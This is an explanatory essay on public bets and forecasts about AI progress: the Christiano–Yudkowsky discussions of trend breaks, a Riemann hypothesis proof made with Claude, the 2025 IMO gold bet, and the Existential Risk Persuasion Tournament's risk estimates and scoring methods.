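Yudkowsky thought that trends in AI sometimes break upward without warning, but he could not say which ones would, just as he could not have said before 2016 that Go was about to break its trend. Cotra suggested betting on many trends at once. She first proposed using MATH, a set of competition math problems, or perhaps six benchmarks. When she, Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion the next day, she proposed that they choose a basket of N measures and bet on whether more than K of them would rise above trend within two or three years. They would define the trend as the relation between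 a model's size and its performance, so that a lab could not break it merely by building a bigger model. She also offered to find someone to do the legwork.

Betting on a basket of trends can turn a modest disagreement into a large one. Suppose Christiano had given each of ten trends a 10% chance of breaking upward, and Yudkowsky had given each 25%. If the trends were independent, the chance of at least three breaks would be 7% by Christiano's estimate and 47% by Yudkowsky's. Christiano would usually have won a bet on any single trend, even if Yudkowsky was right. In practice, one new idea could break several trends together, so the basket would be less informative than ten independent tests, but still more informative than one.

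Yudkowsky agreed in principle that their disagreement should show up in such a portfolio, but he was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break" and about the probabilities. He also expected researchers to aim at whatever people were measuring, so a benchmark could stay on its trend but no longer reflect real ability. People's sense of how intelligent a system seems would be harder to fool, but much harder to bet on.

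Yudkowsky had put the same idea in financial terms the day before. He wanted Christiano, who believed in smooth trends, to sell him cheap insurance against upward breaks. Christiano would sell it only at a price that matched how often he thought trends broke. In the example above, a contract that pays $100 after three breaks is worth $7 to Christiano and $47 to Yudkowsky, so any price in between would suit both. Christiano said they had a bet if Yudkowsky could give him any way to count the breaks. Yudkowsky never named a price, which seems to have stopped the proposal more than anything on Christiano's side.

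But his reluctance follows from his beliefs. Once a measure has two years of data, he is not especially inclined to predict a break in its trend. He expects the surprises in areas nobody has been tracking, which a basket of existing benchmarks leaves out.

### How much one idea can achieve

The most productive exchange was about the size of single innovations. Christiano said he would be surprised if a new idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing. He expected such gains to shrink as fields grew more crowded. Yudkowsky thought he was extremely likely to win a bet on that, and asked whether the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, would have exceeded Christiano's limit.

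Christiano first guessed that it probably would not have. He then read the translation figures in the original paper as showing a gain of about 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, one data point among many, but still forecast that gains of that size would become rarer. He said it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat its sister lab Google Brain at translation the following year with a tenth of the computing.

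Yudkowsky could win this test before the end of the world, and he said he was increasingly optimistic. They then tried to work out what would happen if DeepMind released an astonishing translator in 2023. Christiano would want to know how good Google's existing product was, and whether the market was large enough to have attracted serious effort. DeepMind might compare its system with the best one from a year earlier, or might not publish how much computing it had used. Christiano also found it more surprising for a new method to match an old result with a tenth of the computing than for an old method to need ten times the computing to match a new result. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would release the data to show either for expensive models. They stopped there, meaning to return to it.

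In November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero in his discussion with Christiano. This new program learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that if the claims were true, the result struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. He had first imagined an improvement of ten or a hundred times over MuZero, DeepMind's earlier system, but an outside estimate then put the gain at about four times.

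Christiano said that a fourfold improvement was unremarkable for a benchmark few people had worked on, especially since the field had probably improved about fourfold and then twofold in the preceding years. The new program also combined existing techniques. Karnofsky, who was reading along, asked why the argument hadn't paused when the estimate came in. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, because a fourfold improvement in two years was ordinary for software. Three weeks later he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning a little credit for the better forecast.

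Christiano rightly thought the point was minor, since one result on Atari games is weak evidence about the path to dangerous AI. But the episode supports his complaint about judging surprises afterwards. Yudkowsky had picked the example himself, just after it happened, and it still counted against him once someone estimated the size of the gain.

### Ten trillion dollars and programmers' pay

Yudkowsky also tried working backwards from the end of the world. He asked what observations would make each of them worry that he was living in the other's world. They called these worlds the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

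Spending was one such sign. On 21 September they hid some of their guesses so as not to influence each other. Christiano asked about Google spending $100 billion to train one model, a figure he thought only slightly high. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano's hidden figure would be shocking, such as $10 trillion. Christiano then estimated total spending on building transformative AI at roughly $10 trillion, including research, chip manufacturing and data centers. He admitted that he had read Yudkowsky's guess before naming this figure.

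Yudkowsky said that an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano once spending on a single project passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. The next day he added that if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year, the world would have become much stranger than he expected, and he would concede a great victory.

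These were generous concessions, and a factor of 20 would be a lot of evidence, but none of them had a date. Christiano's view did not require such spending or salaries any time soon, so their absence in any given year would not be evidence for either view. Yudkowsky himself recognized that he had described only ways for Christiano to win.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano owed him something similar in return, and asked him to name the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano answered that he ruled out only things that would themselves cause the doubling. Yudkowsky called this answer "overly valid" because it followed from Christiano's premises without adding anything to them.

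Christiano later suggested some signs that we live in the Eliezerverse. AI might be able to run a factory that builds factories, while companies leave it unused or get little from it. It might be able to replace programmers completely and still attract little investment. DeepMind might demonstrate something worth ten times what the research cost. A judge would struggle to assess each of these, especially what an AI "ought to be able" to do if nobody has tried it.

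### Two views that fit the same present

Most of these attempts failed for the same reason. Each man thought the present looked just as his own view would predict, so each approached near-term questions by extrapolating from past data. Yudkowsky imagined that he would point to a trend he thought supported him, Christiano would agree that it was a fine trend and bet on its continuing, and Yudkowsky would protest that the trend supported his own view. He felt that Christiano, if he had never seen the data, would have predicted fewer breaks than the record contains. Christiano could equally ask why Yudkowsky did not predict more of them.

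Yudkowsky thought they would find it easier to bet if neither could look at graphs. They could start from the values for two consecutive years and guess the rest, which would test their intuitions instead of their ability to read a chart. This method would work only on subjects neither already knew.

Christiano accepted that two people can agree about everything up to the arrival of AGI and disagree about what follows, which he called "fine and symmetrical". He objected to combining that position with a claim about track records. He argued that anyone who calls a way of reasoning "garbage empirically" should be willing to bet on something, because the claim means that the reasoning gives wrong answers somewhere. If Yudkowsky could name a prediction that the method got wrong, Christiano would either explain why the method did not apply or take the bet. If Yudkowsky could not, Christiano argued,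 events so far had not counted against the method.

Yudkowsky softened the charge in response. He said that when he tried to use Christiano's style of thought himself, it explained the past badly, and that he did not understand how it implied one thing and not another. That is a reasonable complaint about an argument he found confusing, but it is much weaker than the charge that people who use it get caught out.

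Christiano makes the stronger case in this exchange. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, but he had not foreseen its victory either. Superforecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky told Christiano that he had not disagreed with them at the time. Still, Christiano's reply only undercuts Yudkowsky's claim to a better track record. It doesn't make a sudden end less likely, because a view can be right about the last three minutes without making special predictions about the next three years.

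Yudkowsky also proposed a looser exercise, in which he and Christiano would say offhand what they expected of AI over the next three years and someone would review the conversation later. A prediction they both endorsed would count for neither. Cotra suggested a spreadsheet, which would be easier to score, but Yudkowsky thought it would be too much work and probably never happen. Christiano thought a conversation would have much of the value, and that it would be revealing if both still felt vindicated at the end.

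### The Riemann hypothesis

One example of what Christiano might concede was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Such a proof would be spectacular but would not earn much money, so Yudkowsky thought it was the sort of thing that might happen before AI had much effect on world output. He did not insist on this example, because he worried that the techniques of the day might suit the problem unusually well while remaining far from AGI.

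Christiano replied that he saw a one-in-three chance of an automated proof of the hypothesis before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky might put the chance above 90%.

Yudkowsky would not go that far. He was confident that rapid growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less confident that the proof would. He put the chance of a proof before the end at perhaps 65% if the end was fairly distant, and 40% if it was about five years away, since the people involved might never get round to that problem. He also worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. Requiring AI to be the cause would fix that, but a judge would find it very hard to establish. Before betting at 80%, let alone 90%, he wanted a specialist's estimate of when growth might reach 7% on its own.

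His figures of 40% and 65% can be consistent with a bet at 80%, because the odds of a bet reflect only the cases in which someone can settle it. Suppose he gave 60% to the proof coming first, 15% to the growth coming first, and 25% to the world ending before either. Nobody could settle the bet in the last case, and among the other cases the probability that the proof comes first is 60/75, or 80%.

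Both could have accepted a bet at even odds with $100 on each side. Ignoring the cases in which nobody could pay, Christiano would have expected to gain about $33 and Yudkowsky, at 80%, $60.

Yudkowsky instead asked whether Christiano would at least agree that a proof before any great AI-driven growth sounded more like the Eliezerverse. Christiano replied the next day that a proof would be "not that surprising". He did not know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might do, and guessed somewhere in the middle. He also expected 7% growth to come relatively late, which left plenty of time for a proof before it. He thought they would learn more from sudden jumps in performance, and this led to the discussion of the factor of four.

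The reply is consistent with his estimate of one in three, since events with that probability often happen. But the reasons he gave for expecting a proof first would fit an estimate of one half better, and he never revised his.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the Lean proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge works at Anthropic and that the code came with a four-page note but no paper.

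The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

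World growth was still far below 7% a year, so the proof came first. To see what Yudkowsky would have gained from a bet, divide the probability he gave to the outcome by the probability Christiano gave to it. This is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm measures the credit in bits. One bit means that one side gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did. If Yudkowsky had committed himself to 80%, he would have earned

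log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.333) = log₂(2.4) ≈ 1.3 bits.

An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would then have favored Yudkowsky by 2.4 to 1, or about 71% to 29%. If the growth had come first, Christiano would have scored log₂(0.667 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.7 bits. If Christiano had raised his estimate to 50%, in keeping with his later comments, Yudkowsky's score for the proof would have fallen to 0.7 bits.

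Yudkowsky did not commit to 80%, so strictly he earned nothing. It would be fair to give him informal credit for saying beforehand that this order of events would fit his view of the world. Christiano also deserves some for saying beforehand that it would not surprise him much.

### Was the proof automated?

Christiano had asked about an "automated proof", and Yudkowsky had written of the hypothesis being "machine-proven". Neither said how much a person could contribute to the proof. If they had bet on those terms, they would now have grounds to dispute the outcome.

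Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then increasingly took the lead, and "far outpaced" him near the finish. He says Claude left him in awe tens of times. On one of those occasions, it suggested the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument, a choice he thought would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

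By this account the proof was not strictly automated, because a leading number theorist chose the direction. Marcus, who stresses how much guidance Claude needed, would presumably judge it the same way. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise of it warrants some caution, although he also had an obvious motive to claim more credit for himself.

The case is much stronger on a looser reading, which requires that AI did most of the difficult work. Rubinstein was still writing a guide to the proof after its release, with the help of three AI systems. His second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that he had yet to prove in ordinary mathematical language, though the Lean proof has no such gaps. Writing a version that mathematicians could read was taking longer than checking the code, which took about a day.

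The looser reading also fits the purpose of the question better. Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether AI would do astonishing things before it transformed the economy, and an AI that needs an expert to direct it can still do astonishing things. But a judge in a bet for money would have to go by the wording, and could reasonably have ruled against Yudkowsky or declared the bet void.

### What Yudkowsky said in 2021 and 2026

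The proof came earlier than almost everyone expected. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and at 2035 just before the announcement, though some forecasters had probably not updated their numbers. Yudkowsky mentioned the 2035 figure in his response. But the question he had discussed with Christiano was about the order of two events, so a proof in 2040 would have earned him the same credit if growth had still been slow.

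In November 2026 he wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which might not be deadly yet, but the same process could lead to something that was.

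In 2021 he had been much less sure that a proof would mean this. He warned that the problem might be "unfairly targetable" by methods still far from AGI. He liked it as a bet partly because he suspected that it might "decouple" from the AI that ends the world. He thought he had a substantial chance of winning, and of being able to tell people so with a year or two left.

The two positions do not directly contradict each other. In 2021 he also said that, on his main view, AI should be able to prove the hypothesis before it reached full AGI. A warning sign has to come before the danger. He may also have changed his mind because of how the proof came about. His old worry applied to techniques that happened to suit one kind of problem, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software. In 2026 he said that earlier successes had left open whether AI was just solving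 famous problems that happened to be easy for it, and that this case was different because people had singled out the problem beforehand.

That last argument is weaker than he made it sound. Choosing a problem in advance prevents anyone from selecting it after the fact, but the problem can still turn out to suit machines, as he had feared in 2021. The proof is good evidence that AI can do remarkable things while the economy grows at an ordinary rate, which was the point he wanted Christiano to concede. The bet they nearly made would not have tested whether the proof also means that an extinction-level AI is close.

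## The mathematics olympiad bet and its result

In that November 2021 exchange of comments, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement that a public exam could settle by a set date. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI made shocking progress at proving theorems in 2023 and then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano replied that a gold in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level".

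The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get 4.5 hours to solve three problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. About 8% win gold. That usually takes five complete solutions, but Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that four were enough in three of the previous ten years.

### How they reached their numbers

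Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, first estimated from memory that the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 was below 4%. Yudkowsky said it was at least 16%, double the Metaculus forecast at the time.

Christiano then went through ten recent papers, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely on four, tough but possible on another four, and a real possibility on the other two. He had underestimated how often a contestant could win gold with only four solutions. He said he was "feeling bad about my 4%" and raised it to 8%. He kept 4% for a narrower claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem on a paper.

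He was more confident about the narrower claim because medals depend partly on luck. An AI would have four attempts between 2022 and 2025, and one of those years' papers might suit it. It could also solve some problems by long mechanical calculation where a student would need insight. A former IMO silver medalist thought, for example, that a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem.

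Yudkowsky also asked how far ahead Christiano could reliably rule things out, since he thought people could rarely do so beyond two years. Christiano answered that he had no fixed horizon and would become less confident as AI got closer to a gold medal. In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved some olympiad problems, Christiano restated the bet without changing his numbers.

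### The terms and the score

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* lists his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16% that an AI would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. These conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build such an AI. The challenge also required developers to release the program openly before the first day of the contest, but neither man wanted to bet on that.

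They staked no money, only credit for the better forecast. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure than 16%, which would have earned him more if he was right and cost him more if he was wrong. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = log₂(2) = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = log₂(1.095) ≈ 0.13 bits,

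or about an eighth of a bit. The scores are lopsided because both men expected no gold. Christiano would have been only slightly less surprised than Yudkowsky if nothing happened, whereas a gold would have been twice as surprising to him.

Each man had a positive expected score by his own estimate. Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04. At that rate, either would need 20 or more such bets to expect a gain of one bit.

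Christiano had wanted more bets because credit from independent questions adds up. He imagined eight questions on which he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12%. He would gain log₂(0.96 ÷ 0.88), or about 0.13 bits, for each event that didn't happen, so he would be one bit ahead if none of the eight did. If one event happened, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.12 ÷ 0.04), or about 1.6 bits, on that question and finish 0.7 bits ahead overall.

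### What Christiano said would change his mind

He also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other forecasts. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI (usually taken to mean AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also suspect he was generally too confident about the future.

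Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% after an AI gold changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so Christiano must have thought a gold 7/3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. Combined with his overall 8%, this gives a 13.3% chance of gold if takeoff would be hard and 5.7% if it would not, since 0.3 × 13.3% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 8%. To be consistent, he would also have to lower his estimates slightly if no AI won gold. He didn't give those lower figures, but the same arithmetic puts them at about 28% for a hard takeoff and 24% for transformative AI by 2040.

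He nevertheless called the bet "mostly just a brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they would learn little about the nature of intelligence from the result. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there would not show that jumps were likely in crowded fields. And because theorem proving had little economic value, the bet did not test his expectation that investors would invest heavily in important technologies before any takeoff.

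These are good reasons, and they make a rise from 30% to 50% look too large. He justified the rise by arguing that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than steady growth in AI model size does. That may be so, but one would expect effort to matter most in a neglected field regardless.

He said a silver or bronze medal would not change his mind at all. A gold in some years but not others, without a solution to the hardest problems, would lead to a smaller update in the same direction.

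### One point short in 2024, gold in 2025

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives their score as 28 points, and gold began at 29. One more point would still not have earned gold under the bet's terms, because the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

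A year later two companies reached gold. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the gold threshold. Three former medalists had graded each proof and agreed on the marks. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had earned the same score, with marks from the IMO's own coordinators. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal language first.

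The result surprised many people who followed the question closely. Shortly before the contest, traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. An OpenAI researcher said the result surprised even many of his colleagues.

### "End of 2025" or "built before the contest"

For much of 2025, traders had argued about which event the two men had predicted. Yudkowsky's original comment was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and he had suggested testing it on past problems that the AI had not seen. Christiano's post required an AI built before the contest it entered. If a company had finished a model in October 2025 that scored gold on that July's olympiad problems, Yudkowsky would have been right by his own wording but lost under Christiano's.

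One trader on Manifold thought a new OpenAI model could settle the bet immediately by taking the 2024 olympiad exam, provided it had never seen the problems. Another objected that the model would have been built after that contest. Christiano joined the discussion and said he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

Christiano later posted a much longer statement of how he would decide the bet. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. It could write many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If humans translated a problem into formal language, they could not make it easier or give away the answer. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would assume it had followed the rules unless there was a clear sign it hadn't.

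Christiano said he would have raised his forecast to 10% under a looser version that allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of the year. Yudkowsky would then have earned log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.7 bits, for a gold. Christiano would have given a far higher figure if an AI could try any past paper at any time, but he did not think either of them had meant that.

The July results made most of this unnecessary, because both companies announced within a week of the contest. Readers still disagreed for a while. Two of them posted the same OpenAI announcement under Christiano's original post. One said it met Yudkowsky's "end of 2025" wording, and the other said it did not count yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. A later comment there reports that the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won the bit.

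### Did an AI solve the hardest problem?

Christiano's second prediction gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the "hardest" problem under the same conditions. He would have liked to choose that problem after seeing each exam paper, but he thought a fixed rule was safer. Under that rule, problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or unless it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In either case, problem 3 counts as the hardest instead.

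| Contest | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | The rule picks | Solved by an AI at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No |

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that neither the OpenAI nor the Google model solved problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, and that no language model found even the right answer. Another company, Harmonic, also solved only the other five problems.

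The second exception determines the 2024 result because it makes the rule pick problem 3, one of the two combinatorics problems that the systems failed to solve, instead of problem 6. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which Google DeepMind calls the hardest in the competition; only five of the 609 contestants solved it. Without the exception, Christiano's prediction would have depended on the time limit, which AlphaProof probably exceeded on that problem.

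Christiano wrote the exception in 2021 because he expected combinatorics to be especially hard for machines. Problem 6 in 2024 was about functions that satisfy a given equation, a type of problem he thought AI had a better chance of solving. Soon after he posted the rule, a reader warned that the contest's organisers don't choose problems to be hard for computers. Christiano accepted this and said it would be fair to mark him down if an AI solved a "hardest" problem that turned out to be mechanical.

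Christiano earned no bits for being right, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this event. If Yudkowsky had said 16% here too, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.96 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.19 bits.

Christiano would have won a side bet that he suggested in 2021. He thought that if an AI won gold, there was only a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, because Yudkowsky thought AI more likely to jump straight past human level. Both gold-winning models solved five. At those odds Christiano would have gained log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.68 bits, two thirds of what he lost on the medal bet.

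### What the two men have said since

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz called the outcome "not super clear cut", because Christiano's doubts had largely been about the hardest problem. That describes Christiano's view fairly, but he had also given a separate probability for the gold medal, and that prediction failed.

Epoch AI argues that the gold was little evidence of new abilities. Evan Chen, the coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale up to 50. The five problems that the models solved in 2025 had ratings of 25 or less, and the sixth had a rating of 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as those five, so the main advance was in reliability in writing complete proofs without a second attempt.

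This makes the gold medal weaker evidence of a sudden leap in 2025. It matters less for the bet, which tested what two people expected in 2021. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

Christiano commented most fully on his forecast in a statement he posted on Manifold before the result. He blamed his first, very low estimates on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also said that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano had made a mistake there. But he did not think this explained everything, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

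Before the contest, Yudkowsky told traders on Manifold that he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled and "hopefully write that up". They do not appear to have published a write-up.

Christiano also does not appear to have published new figures for a hard takeoff or for transformative AI after the gold. Under his own terms, he needed to make only part of the planned change, because no AI had solved the hardest problem. In a 2023 interview, two years before the gold, he had also put the chance of advanced AI by 2040 at 40%. If by advanced AI he meant transformative AI, he had already reached the figure he promised, for other reasons.

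It is therefore unclear how he would keep the promise now. His planned move from 25% to 40% doubled the odds, and doubling them again from 40% would give 57%. But he planned that change when he gave the event an 8% chance. By July 2025, AI had already come within a point of gold and traders gave another attempt about even odds, so he had much of the evidence before AI won the medal. After the market resolved, one reader commented under Christiano's post that they had lost track of the two men's underlying models.

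## Forecasting tournaments and other registered predictions

The olympiad bet tested two people on one question and earned the winner one bit of credit. In a forecasting tournament, people from both camps can answer dozens of questions without having to find an opponent or agree on odds. The largest one on threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited subject experts and superforecasters, and paid them partly for changing each other's minds.

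### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, Bridget Williams and the institute count 89 as superforecasters and 80 as experts. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 answered as AI specialists. The experts were not a representative sample of their professions, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to revise them and write up their reasons. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, said the write-ups should persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The institute gave prizes for good write-ups.

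For AI, "extinction" meant that AI had cut the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that it had killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a post on the results, the institute and Rose Hadshar give these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
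| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is far below what Yudkowsky or Colbourn would say, and the same as the "maybe 3%" that Marcus gave in 2025. The tournament therefore compared people who thought extinction very unlikely with people who thought it fairly unlikely, and provides little information about those who expect it.

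Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only once, when asked after the tournament how they would spend $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, so they presumably favored AI in the other questions because they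 believed it was underfunded relative to its risk.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Suppose the institute had waited until 2100 to score the extinction forecasts. If AI had killed everyone, nobody could collect a prize. If it had not, the superforecasters would have given the outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%. The superforecasters would then have earned

log₂(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.04 bits

after a wait of 78 years. That is no incentive to think hard in 2022.

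For questions about the years after 2030, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The most accurate of these predictions scored highest, and the institute could calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts were in.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a report written shortly before the tournament, explains the reasoning behind this. In the basic version, an organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each to predict the other's median forecast. Each team knows that the other has similar skill and the same evidence. If a team expects the other to study the question carefully, its best prediction is whatever careful study suggests, which is also its best guess at the truth.

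But if each team expected the other to write 50% for everything, both could write 50% and get perfect scores without honest effort. The organiser therefore needs rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. No rule can prevent all the forecasters from relying on the same bad assumption, in which case they will predict each other well and all be wrong about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

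In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%. An optimist could take this as a sign that better judges are less worried.

The superforecasters' higher scores are weak evidence that they are better at predicting the future. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. As the institute acknowledges, superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they knew each other's opinions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,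 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated how high others would put the long-range danger, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

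Several participants commented under the announcement and gave mostly mundane explanations. One, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. Another doubted that anyone could resolve such complicated questions in a comment thread, and had wanted calls. A third suspected that the experts were inclined to overrate the danger and the superforecasters to underrate it, and that strong team identities made both more stubborn. Many participants also dropped out, with one reader citing rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

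Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides may not have converged because participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when no embarrassing result would arrive for decades. Four months of discussion should have brought people who weighed evidence impartially closer together. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

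The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky found that both their views fitted the present. This agreement may be consistent with their disagreement about long-run risk, because someone who expects a sudden catastrophe late in the century has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

A survey of the public casts doubt on all the very small estimates. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, the public's estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, since the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could be as large as the eightfold gap between the groups.

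### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some readers blamed the participants for the stalemate. Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while answering a dozen other questions. By then the institute had run a smaller, more intensive study, partly to find out whether deeper engagement would bring the two sides closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes this study, which involved 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

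The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The study team found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then through a wider search. The typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31.

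The optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
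| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

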